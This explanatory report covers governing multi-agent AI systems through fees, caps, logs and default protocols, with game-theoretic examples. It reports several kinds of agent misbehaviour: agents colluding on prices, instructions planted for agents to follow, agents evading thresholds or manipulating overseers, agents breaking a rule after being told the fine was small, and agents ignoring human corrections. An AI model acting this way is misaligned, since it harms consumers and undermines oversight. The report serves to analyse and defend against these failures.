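# Setting the Rules of the Environment for Multi-Agent AI Systems: Incentives, Capability Limits, Audit Logs and Default Protocols

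## What an overseer of AI agents can set from outside

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, observes the result and repeats. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when what one does affects what the others do or know. Often nobody can inspect or retrain all the agents, because they belong to different owners. An overseer may still control the environment where they interact, and can decide which actions bring rewards or penalties, which actions are possible, what is logged and which procedures agents follow by default.

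*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote for the Australian government, describes an online marketplace where several large businesses sell the same kinds of goods. Each business deploys a sales agent and tells it to maximise profit margin. The marketplace's terms forbid price-fixing, no one asks the agents to collude, and the agents don't need to message each other. But each agent can see its competitors' prices. Over many adjustments, it learns that rivals match every price cut, so cutting only lowers everyone's margin, and that they often follow a price rise. Prices settle well above the competitive level, so shoppers pay more.

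The marketplace's operator cannot access any seller's model, but it could charge a fee for each price change or limit how many changes an agent makes in an hour. It could also turn away agents with unregistered owners, keep a time-stamped record of every price, and require all sellers to post offers through one standard interface. Reid and colleagues would have the operator watch for matching price rises across sellers and suspend the agents responsible. Some of these choices can backfire. For example, a limit on price changes slows price cuts as much as price rises.

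Each seller in this example is a principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts and who answers for it. The operator is an overseer, meaning anyone who can set rules for the shared environment, whether a deploying firm, a platform, a standards body or a government. The shared environment consists of the networks, marketplaces, tools and records through which agents affect one another. A boundary condition is a rule imposed from outside the agents that holds whatever their goals are. The quota on the marketplace's server is a boundary condition because the server rejects any price change over the limit. An instruction in an agent's prompt is not one, since it works only if the agent follows it.

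An overseer can set four kinds of boundary conditions. Incentives, such as fees and deposits, change what an action costs or earns. Capability limits restrict what an agent can do, what resources it can use and how fast it can act. They include circuit breakers, which slow or halt activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. Transparency means that agents have identities and leave logs that others can check. Defaults are the standard interfaces and procedures that agents use unless someone chooses different ones.

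### How acceptable agents form a failing system

Each sales agent in the marketplace does what its owner asked, and might well pass any test of it alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures among agents by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to work together among agents that share a goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation among agents that ought to compete.

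To show miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. One learned the US convention of pulling right to let an emergency vehicle through, and the other learned the Indian convention of pulling left. A separate model described each road scene to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5 percent), while models without the fine-tuning failed in 2 (5 percent). The models are old and the sample is small, but the result hardly depends on skill, because each convention works only if both drivers follow it. An overseer can solve the problem by choosing one side for everyone, without making either driver more skilled.

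Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating, except where decisions must be made in a split second or sending messages uses too many resources. They are less hopeful about conflict. They define it broadly, as any outcome that could have been better for some agent without being worse for another, so it need not involve hostility. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance of calls to an online service. Each has its own task and no reason to hold back, so together they use up the allowance early and every task stalls, even those of agents that made few calls. Aligning each agent more closely with its own principal does not remove the problem when the principals want different things, and more capable agents may make it worse.

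Collusion has occurred in real markets. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and co-authors, which found that margins at German petrol stations rose roughly 36 percent in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing software. The programs had no explicit way to communicate with each other. They were also much simpler than an agent built on a language model, which suggests that the effect does not require sophisticated software.

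Some failures have little to do with goals. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that the list had existed and become corrupted, and the whole group set about recovering it, even as humans repeatedly told them it had never existed. Inventing the list was an ordinary error for a language model, but it spread because the shared file system gave the other agents apparent evidence for it.

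### Who can act, and where their reach ends

The number of controls an overseer can use depends on whose agents they are. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance, at minimum, any two interacting agents share.

In a single-organisation setting, one firm owns every agent. It sets their objectives and permissions, runs the environment and can intervene anywhere, though it may depend on a vendor for the underlying model. Rules set from outside the agents are convenient here but not essential, since the firm could also change the agents themselves. The firm does not control agents it does not own, and it can easily overlook that one has joined the system. For example, a company may think of its customer-service system as internal, but if a customer writes in through a personal agent, the system now includes an independent agent.

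In the shared-rules setting, several organisations accept a common framework. Each firm governs its own agents and cannot look inside anyone else's. The framework governs what passes between them, through an agreement (covering testing duties, liability and how to settle disputes) and through infrastructure such as message formats, identity systems and monitoring. The participants may negotiate the framework themselves, or a go-between such as a marketplace may set the terms. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite two national regulators because both work within one international framework. Once a firm's agent has committed to a deal or handed over data, the firm cannot reverse the act alone. A seller also usually profits when its agent colludes, which gives it little reason to prevent collusion, so the framework has to make the safeguards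 compulsory.

In the open setting, no common rules or single overseer cover all the agents. A firm can restrict its own agent to a few tools and narrow tasks, and treat every unfamiliar agent as a possible adversary. Or it can give its agent wide scope but let it deal only with agents that have adopted the same voluntary standards. Reid and colleagues call this second option polycentric governance because it involves several independent authorities. It needs public registries of identity and reputation, which they found largely immature and which firms can't build without collective action.

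Much of this had not yet been put into practice by mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and concluded that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding, where one agent would start several others to work on parts of a task. Agents belonging to different staff could also interact by accident through shared documents, calendars or code. Customer-facing systems mostly passed a query from one component to the next, often with only one agent active at a time. These findings come from a selection of interviews and may soon be out of date. Links between firms had begun to appear. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that let cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases and let the merchant and banks recognise that an agent was buying.

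### From robot traffic laws to electronic institutions

The idea of governing agents through their surroundings is older than language models. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) imagined a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each with its own programmer. Having one person program all the robots was unrealistic, and that person would have had to rework everything whenever a robot was added or removed. Leaving the robots to resolve each encounter themselves, or to appeal to a central controller, could require too much negotiation. The paper proposed social laws as a middle course. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate.

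Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out how much such laws restrict robots moving on a square grid. If the robots cannot sense each other, a law can prevent collisions by making them all move constantly along one winding route that visits every square, but this leaves them no choice of route. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a robot whose target is one square behind it must make 9,999 moves to get there. If robots can sense their immediate neighbours, a law can instead use one-way lanes and first-come, first-served junctions. Provided there are not too many robots for the grid, they still never collide, and they can plan routes close to the best available. The freedom a safe rule can leave therefore depends on what the agents can perceive. Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved that the general problem of finding a good law by computer is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as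 cases grow.

All of this holds only if every programmer obeys the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that some laws might be irrational to follow when agents have different designers, and that the theory had neglected this question.

Researchers on electronic institutions studied how to deal with agents they could not rely on. An electronic institution is a software environment that enforces the conventions of an activity, such as an auction, on everyone who takes part. Noriega (2006), in *Fencing the Open Fields*, likened it to a fenced plot in an open field, where agents "play on a safe level ground". One of his examples, MASFIT, let software agents bid in the fish auctions of several ports alongside human buyers in the hall. The market attached its own program, called a governor, to each buying agent, and all information between the agent and the auction passed through it. Buyers kept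 their bidding strategies private. MASFIT was working but still in user trials when Noriega wrote, so it is stronger evidence for the design than for its commercial success.

### Preventing an act or punishing it

A governor of this sort can make it impossible for an agent to break a rule. In *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, Criado, Argente and colleagues call this regimentation. The system lets through only the actions that the rules permit. They contrast it with enforcement, in which an agent can break a rule and the institution sanctions the agent afterwards.

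Prevention works only against acts that a filter can recognise as they happen, which limits its apparent advantage over punishment. The marketplace's server can refuse a price change that exceeds a quota, but it cannot block collusion, because each price is lawful on its own and only the pattern is an offence. Criado and colleagues add that no one can control every action in an open system, and that breaking a rule is sometimes useful, as when an agent does so to keep the organisation working. Some designers therefore combine prevention and punishment, blocking unauthorised access outright and punishing failures to meet obligations.

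Punishment works only if the institution notices the breach. Criado and colleagues show this with mWater, a simulated market for water rights. The law requires the buyer and seller to register a transfer within fifteen days, but registration starts only if they choose to start it. If they don't, the market's records still list the seller as the owner, and no check inside the market reveals that the seller is still using water that now belongs to the buyer. Criado and colleagues propose a grievance procedure so that an injured party can report the facts from outside the market.

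An overseer of AI agents must also decide whom to punish. Reid and colleagues note that an agent may have a short-lived identity and that dismissal and liability do not deter it. A penalty therefore has to fall on the agent's principal or change a payoff that is part of the agent's task.

### How much outside rules can carry

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind extend the idea of a sandbox to a whole economy. They use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. Such an economy can arise by design or by accident, and its boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable. They warn that the present course leads to an accidental and highly permeable one, in which a crash among agents could spill over into ordinary markets. As a precedent, they cite the flash crash of 2010, a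 sudden collapse in US share prices that they attribute to automated trading. They add that no single actor controls permeability. A marketplace can restrict access to its own platform, but it cannot stop firms from sending their agents elsewhere.

Many of the same researchers then made a more ambitious proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. For example, one agent gathers company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis and a coordinator assembles a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Testing each agent separately would miss a capability that exists only in the network.

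They propose four layers of defence. The first is market design, which includes most of the measures described above: charges on harmful side effects, automatic halts, identities tied to legal owners, and records that resist tampering. The second sets minimum safety standards for each agent, the third is monitoring by people and software, and the fourth is law, common standards and insurance. Together the layers protect strongly only if they tend not to fail at the same time, which is not guaranteed. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and co-authors, which found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. An AI monitor may therefore share the blind spots of the agents it watches.

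It is disputed whether such rules could provide much of a system's safety or can only supplement agents that are already well aligned, and *Distributional AGI Safety* contains both positions. The paper suggests that a multi-agent system may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single powerful AI. The overseer would regulate transactions that anyone can record, instead of having to align an opaque process inside a model. Such rules also apply to agents whose makers the overseer has never met. But the paper also says that the market's effectiveness depends on the agents in it, and it requires each agent to be individually aligned.

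There is evidence for each view, from different kinds of failure. In the driving experiment, a common rule would have helped where better agents would not. Reid and colleagues also report a study by Barrak of a chain of agents that planned, executed and criticised a task. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In that chain, improving one agent does more good than adding another rule about how the agents interact.

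The harder disagreement is about agents that work against the rules. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, so they want the triggers hidden and changeable. They also accept that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its actions, or capture the market's own infrastructure. If agents can do that, external rules hold only as long as the agents are disposed to respect them, which is close to the sceptics' view. The overseer can rely on the rules more if harmful acts must still pass through a few channels that it can watch and close. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures are not yet fully developed, so neither side can point to a working large-scale system.

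The answer also depends on the setting. A firm that owns all its agents can work on the agents and the rules together. A marketplace operator can demand test results before entry but has to accept a good deal without verification. In the open setting, a firm controls the least of the environment and no one can require a stranger's agent to be well aligned, so the firm relies most on outside limits.

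## Diagnosing the failure before choosing a lever

An overseer who picks a lever before working out why the agents fail can easily pick one that has no effect. A fine does little to help two drivers who follow different conventions, and a standard message format does not stop agents from draining a shared allowance. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps distinguish these cases.

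*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an interaction by its players, the strategies available to each, the payoff each gets from every combination of choices, and what each knows when choosing. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria, and some may be bad for everyone.

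Incentives change the payoffs. Hao and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward, equal to the action's measured harm multiplied by a weight. Capability limits remove strategies. In the same notation, a limit sets an action's probability to zero once its harm passes a threshold.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) borrows a distinction from economics between hidden information, such as a seller's knowledge that a used car is defective, and hidden action, such as an employee's lack of effort. Transparency can help with hidden information, because an inspection can reveal the defect before a sale. An employer who may be unable to observe effort can still tie a bonus to results.

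When a game has several equilibria, a default affects which one each player expects the others to choose. It does not change the players, strategies or payoffs.

Any such description is a simplification. As Hao and colleagues point out, a language-model agent can act by writing almost any text, so no overseer can list all its strategies. The description only needs to capture the few choices that produce the failure.

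### When each agent gains by taking more

Suppose agents from two firms use the same online data service, which slows down under heavy load. Each agent can restrain its use or take as much as it can. If both restrain their use, each completes work worth 3. If only one takes as much as it can, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets 1. The table shows one agent's payoff with and without a fee of 1.5 on taking.

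| The other agent's choice | Restrain | Take, no fee | Take, fee of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Takes | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

Without a fee, an agent gets 1 more by taking than by showing restraint, whatever the other agent does, so restraint is what game theorists call strictly dominated. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, both agents take and end up with 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had shown restraint.

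Any fee above 1 reverses the comparison in both rows, so restraint becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does. Neither agent then takes, so neither pays the fee. A fee of 0.5 is worse for the agents than no fee, since both still take and each keeps only 0.5. These figures assume the overseer catches every breach; if some go unnoticed, the fee has to be larger.

A hard cap that removes the option to take also gives each agent 3, and it works even if the agents ignore fees. But it must cover both agents, because if the overseer caps only one, the other takes and the capped agent gets 0.

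A log alone does not change the agents' behavior when they meet only once. It records who took, but taking still gives an agent 1 more than restraining. An agent would take even if it could see the other's move before choosing. A default setting of "restrain" also fails, because each agent gains by switching it off.

Repetition makes the log useful. Suppose each agent holds back until the other takes, then takes in every later round. Let δ be the chance that another round follows. Continued restraint has an expected total payoff of 3/(1 − δ). Taking now yields 4 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when δ is one third or more, provided each agent can see what the other did. Both agents taking in every round is also an equilibrium, so the log makes restraint possible but does not ensure it. A default can now help the agents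 settle on the better equilibrium.

### When the agents only need to match

Two other agents exchange invoices and can write dates with either the day or the month first. If they use the same order, each gets 2. If they don't, each gets 0, because one of them reads 3 April as 4 March. Using either order together is an equilibrium, and both equilibria have the same payoffs, so the agents can't use the payoffs to choose between them. If each picked at random, they would fail half the time.

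Here a default is enough, provided it reaches both agents and each expects the other to follow it. An agent then loses 2 if it doesn't put the day first, so the overseer needs no fee, cap or log.

Reid and colleagues give a more realistic example. A company chatbot passes an employee's travel request to a booking agent in plain language, without naming the departure airport or the cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. Nobody gained from the mistake. A standard form would have shown two empty fields and prompted the agent to ask. But a form can still fail between firms if they define a field such as "deadline" differently.

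Sometimes agents want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with a game in which two players prefer different meeting points but would both rather meet than not. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, whereas people typically take turns. A default can help the agents coordinate, but it favours one side, so the overseer should expect a dispute over which default to adopt.

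The same situation can pose either kind of problem, depending on the numbers. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which six players start with 40 units each and pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's savings. Each player's fair share is 20 units.

Suppose the other five players pay their shares. If the risk of catastrophe is 90 percent, a player who also pays keeps 20, while one who pays nothing keeps 4 on average. Each player does best by paying if the others do, so the group mainly needs a reason to expect that everyone will pay. At a risk of 10 percent, a player who pays nothing keeps 36 on average. The whole group is then better off abandoning the target, so low payments are not a failure that needs fixing. The overseer can't distinguish the two cases from low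 payments alone and has to estimate the risk before intervening.

### When outsiders pay, or nobody chose the outcome

Collusion can have the same payoffs as the shared data service. Suppose the two agents are sellers, restraint means keeping the price high, and taking means undercutting the rival. If both keep prices high, each gets 3. If only one undercuts, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both undercut, each gets 1. But here the overseer wants them to undercut each other, because high prices harm shoppers, whose payoffs are not in the table.

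Measures that protect a shared resource can damage a market. Sellers can keep prices high more easily when they interact repeatedly and can see each other's past prices. A log may therefore help them collude if they can all read it, whereas restricting access to the marketplace may help it catch them. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language-model agents tended to cooperate instead of settling at the Nash equilibrium in a game where firms choose how much to produce. Cooperation between competing firms means producing less and charging more.

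In a cascade, an error or a malicious instruction passes from agent to agent, and each treats it as valid. Suppose five agents work in sequence, each gets its step right 95 percent of the time, and none corrects another's mistakes. If their errors are independent, the final result is right only about 77 percent of the time. Charging the agents a fee does little to prevent these errors because no agent chose them or gains from them, though a fine on the principal may lead it to test the system better. Checks between steps and narrower permissions do more to contain the damage.

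An outsider may start a cascade on purpose, planting instructions that benefit the outsider but not the agents that pass them on. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow.

### Whether agents follow their payoffs

The worked games assume that agents choose the option with the highest payoff, but early language models often did not. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, a survey by Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), found that models such as GPT-4 struggled to pick the best option consistently, even in games with two players and two choices each.

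In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games. The models came fairly close to game theory's predictions in competitive games and differed little from one another in coordination games. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation also changed between versions, rising from 8.3 to 56.8 percent among Google's Flash models and falling from 50.3 to 1.5 percent among OpenAI's small models. An overseer who sets a fee based on one version's behavior may have to reset it after an upgrade.

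Some of this cooperation could be profitable, since the players met repeatedly. The last of the ten rounds is a better test of whether a model cooperates only for profit, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating entirely in that round, as a payoff-maximiser would, but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, reports results much closer to the theory. Six recent models, instructed to pursue selfish goals, all consistently refused to cooperate in dilemmas played only once. The instructions probably explain part of the difference from Affonso's results.

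Huynh and colleagues tested the effect of instructions on five models of the kind that firms might run in large numbers. When the prompt stated no goal, three of the five paid about a fair share into the pool even at zero risk of catastrophe, when every unit was wasted. A fourth, Grok 4.20, paid in nearly everything it had, and the fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, paid almost nothing. When the prompt said that only the agent's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its average payment at zero risk from 18 units to 0.3. But at a risk of 10 percent it paid 19.8, about as much as at 90 percent. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low payment at low risk to a fair share at high risk.

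In separate questions, three of the models mostly identified which choice had the higher payoff at each level of risk, yet they paid nearly the same amount regardless, so a failure to work out the payoffs doesn't fully explain their behavior. A strong aversion to risk could explain paying at 10 percent risk, but not at zero. The study covers one game, with ten plays per condition, and two of the models ran without extended reasoning, so it provides little evidence about the strongest current systems. It does show that an agent's correct answer about a fee is a poor predictor of whether the agent will act accordingly.

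The wording of a prompt can also change how agents behave. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compared prompts with identical payoffs and estimated that describing a game as sharing between friends, rather than as business, raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points. The estimate comes from reanalysing published rates for three models, so it is weaker evidence than a new experiment. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that switching from English to Vietnamese often reversed which models did well. In one Vietnamese condition, where the payoffs were a tenth of their usual size, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them. That model is now old, but the mistake suggests checking that agents understand a fee's units and treat it as a loss.

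Other results favour the theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested models that were told how similar the other player was to them. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10 made no real difference, as the theory predicts, because the ranking of the options stays the same. Raising the benefit of cooperation made most of the models cooperate more readily, though it had no effect on the GPT model. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents which predict the others' play and respond well to it eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. But this may happen too late for an overseer, and in repeated games the equilibrium could be collusive.

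Errors in the tests can distort all such findings. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrected an earlier version of its benchmark, which had recorded the software's fallback values as models' choices and compared their play with the wrong equilibrium.

Payoffs matter even when an agent ignores them, because its principal may respond to them. A firm that keeps paying fines can rewrite the agent's instructions or replace it. Huynh and colleagues simulated replacement by letting agents copy those that earned more. In a population of six, this favoured the model that paid least. At a 90 percent risk, groups chosen this way reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent when models were chosen at random. The game description may therefore be a better predictor of which agents firms will keep than of what a given agent will do today.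 An overseer who needs results at once should test the fee on the actual agents, or use a cap.

### Working through a case

Reid and colleagues describe an insurance market with a few sellers and many shopping agents, each acting for a consumer. One seller lowers its price slightly, and the agents all switch to it at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats.

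The overseer begins by listing the agents and their principals, including agents that outsiders bring in. The overseer should also note which agents run on the same model, since these may react alike. In the insurance market, the list contains the sellers, the shopping agents and the consumers behind them.

The next task is to map who can affect whom. Agents affect each other through shared files, budgets and prices as well as through messages. The shopping agents never communicate, but each purchase helps move a price that all the others see.

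Then the overseer asks who gains from the bad outcome. If the agents' principals gain and outsiders are harmed, collusion is the likely explanation. If each agent gains from its own act but all lose from the combined effect, the problem resembles the shared data service. In the insurance market, no one gains steadily. The overseer can also ask whether an agent would act differently if it knew what the others were about to do. An agent using the wrong date format would change it, while one draining a shared resource would continue. A shopping agent that foresaw the surge might stay where it was, which suggests a timing problem.

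The available remedies depend on what the overseer can observe. Reid and colleagues distinguish failures with missing records from failures where the records are complete but the decisive step is hard to find. Better logs and analysis help with both. In other failures, no single step is decisive because many reasonable actions together caused the harm. The insurance market is an example, so the operator has to measure total switching instead of searching for a culprit.

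Finally, someone must be able to intervene in time. No seller or consumer sees the whole pattern, and a human reviewer at the marketplace may be too slow. An automatic delay between an agent's decision and the switch could slow the cycle, but a fine imposed weeks later would not.

A trial can still overturn a plausible diagnosis. In experiments by Huynh and colleagues, groups of Qwen3-235B almost never reached the target. The agents usually paid for nine rounds and then stopped in the last, as often when their payment was needed as when it was not. The failure looked like free-riding, but the agents seemed to be responding to the round number rather than the stakes, so collecting the last payment automatically might work better than a fine.

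As a starting point for overuse, the table lists a quota before a fee because agents respond unevenly to payoffs. If the overseer can't judge how much each agent needs, a fee may be the better first choice.

| Failure | First lever | Second lever | Sign of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Defaults: one standard format or rule | Transparency: show agents which convention others use | Agents know the default and depart from it because that pays |
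| Overuse of a shared resource | Capability limits: a quota that covers every user | Incentives: a fee above the gain from taking | Agents cut back once they learn the others' plans, without a quota or fee |
| Hidden information or effort | Transparency: checks on claims and work | Incentives: payment for verified results | Claims and effort pass inspection, but results stay poor |
| Collusion | Transparency: price records that the overseer can compare | Incentives: penalties on the principals | Prices rise together even where sellers can't see each other, which suggests a shared cost |
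| Cascade | Capability limits: narrow permissions and stops between steps | Transparency: a record of where each input came from | Agents make the same error when working alone |
| Synchronised reactions | Capability limits: delays and circuit breakers | Incentives: a charge for rapid switching | Swings continue after agents' actions are spread out in time |

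## Setting fees, fines and deposits

A fee lets agents continue an activity at a price, while a fine is meant to stop it. The usual rule for setting a fee, from the economist Arthur Pigou, is to charge whoever takes an action an amount equal to the harm it does to others (an externality). Charging a Pigouvian fee requires measuring that harm but not proving misconduct.

### Charging for harm and for traffic

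Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to a shared database that agents search by meaning instead of exact wording. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes everyone else's searches less accurate and more expensive. Their fee would depend on how closely each new entry resembles verified entries already in the database. An agent would pay a high fee to add text that is 95 percent redundant and a low one to add something new that others can verify.

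Suppose a duplicate is worth 3 cents to the agent that writes it and costs the other agents 5 cents in total. A 5-cent fee stops the agent from writing it but still lets through any entry worth more than the harm it does. If the operator underestimates the harm and charges only 2 cents, the agent pays and writes the duplicate. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax set below the true harm leaves part of that harm unpriced. A fee set too high keeps out useful entries.

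Similarity is only a rough measure of harm. An agent could reword a duplicate or add invented details to make it look new. Tomašev and colleagues note that redundancy is sometimes harmless or even desirable, so wider use of the fee would require ways to estimate what information is worth in each setting. For example, when two agents independently confirm a figure, the second entry is redundant but makes the figure more trustworthy.

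The database's operator would collect the fee, and keeping the money would give it a reason to overstate the harm. It could return the money to users instead, but paying an equal share for each agent would reward anyone who registers extra agents.

Agents can do harm through volume alone because sending a message costs them almost nothing. An agent can bombard a seller with offers, query a service without pause or probe other agents for weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny charge on each interaction, modelled on the Tobin tax, a levy on financial transactions intended to curb rapid trading. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sends ten messages a day pays one cent, while one that sends a million pays $1,000.

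The platform that carries the messages can collect this charge just by counting them. An agent can't lower its total by splitting its messages among a thousand identities, unless each identity gets a free allowance. But agents can avoid some of the charge by packing several requests into one message or moving their conversation elsewhere. The charge also falls on useful messages, such as a booking agent's question about the departure airport, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it has downsides. It deters floods of messages but not fraud, because a single fraudulent message may bring in far more than it costs.

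### How large a fine must be

A fine has to be large enough to make up for violations that go undetected. Suppose two sellers earn 1,000 each per round if they collude and 800 each if they compete, so each gains 200 by colluding. If a colluding seller pays a fine S with probability p, it expects to keep 1,000 − pS. Competing is at least as profitable when 800 ≥ 1,000 − pS, which means pS ≥ 200.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition as pS ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the extra profit from collusion and S is the total expected loss from the sanction, including sales lost during a suspension. In the paper's simulated market, fines took 35, 75 or 100 percent of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. The table applies those rates to the two sellers.

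| Fine, as a share of the round's profit | Fine on a colluding seller | Detection needed if no honest seller pays | Detection needed if honest sellers pay in 10% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 350 | 57% | 65% |
| 75% | 750 | 27% | 35% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 20% | 28% |

The last column shows the effect of false positives. Mistaken fines make competing less profitable, so the overseer has to catch a larger share of real collusion to compensate. At the highest false-positive rate, an honest seller would lose 80 a round on average and might leave the market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used software to look for suspicious patterns, such as firms changing their output in step or each concentrating on a different product. They set it to produce few false positives to avoid discouraging real competition, and accepted that it would miss some collusion early on.

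The gain and the chance of detection must cover the same period. If the overseer has a 20 percent chance of detecting collusion in each round, collusion lasts five rounds on average and gains the seller 1,000, which equals the top fine. If the overseer audits only once every 20 rounds, the gain reaches 4,000, and a fine of one round's profit cannot deter collusion even if every audit detects it.

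Penalties that escalate can close this gap. In the simulated market, a firm first received a warning, then rising fines and finally a suspension of, for example, five rounds. A five-round suspension costs a seller 4,000 in competitive profit, so a 5 percent chance of one would cancel out a gain of 200. Because the warning costs nothing, it protects honest firms from the software's mistakes, but it also leaves a colluder's first offence unpunished. Since sanctions expire or ease after good behaviour, a firm could alternate between colluding and complying, or keep its behaviour just below the threshold that triggers a case. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list both tactics among the loopholes that designers should test for.

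A real marketplace can see each seller's revenue but often not its costs, so it may have to base fines on sales. If it takes a percentage of each sale, high prices may increase its own income, which gives it little reason to look for collusion.

### Who feels the penalty

The deterrence condition assumes that whoever chooses the action also bears the loss. An AI agent usually has no money of its own, and Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that it does not by default value money or freedom. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers a similar objection by defining agents by their behaviour, so an AI can count as an agent without fearing punishment if it acts in ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes. Rauba and colleagues argue that economic models may suit AI agents better than they suit people, because developers explicitly train agents to optimise an objective.

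Both replies work only if the penalty makes the agent's objective harder to achieve. An agent instructed to maximise profit after fines has a reason to avoid them, but one instructed to maximise sales does not. An overseer's fine can therefore change behaviour through the agent's instructions, its training or its principal's decision to change the agent.

Instructions work fastest, since the overseer can require a notice of the fine in every agent's prompt. But the notice can backfire. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told purchasing agents to use only certified suppliers, the cheapest of which cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent, though five of the twelve models still complied every time. The fine was too small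 to deter an agent that maximises its payoff, and mentioning it seems to have led some models to treat breaking the rule as something they could pay for. An overseer that can't set a large enough fine may do better to state only the rule.

Other trials also give mixed results. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish did not raise agents' contributions to a group, while in *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated citizens committed fewer crimes when they perceived punishments as harsher. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), sanctions did not change the behaviour of the agent that received nearly all of them.

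An agent can learn to avoid a penalty that is applied during training. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a study by Chica and co-authors of pricing programs that learned by trial and error. Collusion fell towards zero as the researchers increased the penalty for pricing above the market average. By contrast, fining a language-model agent already in use normally does not change the underlying model. Only someone who trains the model can use training penalties, so an outside overseer usually cannot.

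A fine changes behavior more slowly through the principal than through the agent's prompt, but the principal's response does not depend on whether the agent understands the fine. The bill has to show which agent incurred the fine and why, so that the principal knows what to change. A large firm may still treat occasional fines as a cost of business. If neither the agent nor its principal responds, the overseer can use sanctions that remove the agent. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists several, including deregistering an agent and barring it from certain activities, but warns that they are difficult to design.

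### Deposits and principals who cannot pay

A fine can take no more than the principal has. If a colluding seller has only 400, a fine of 1,000 takes only 400, so the chance of detection must reach 50 percent instead of 20 to deter collusion. A deposit avoids this problem because the overseer already holds the money when the agent acts.

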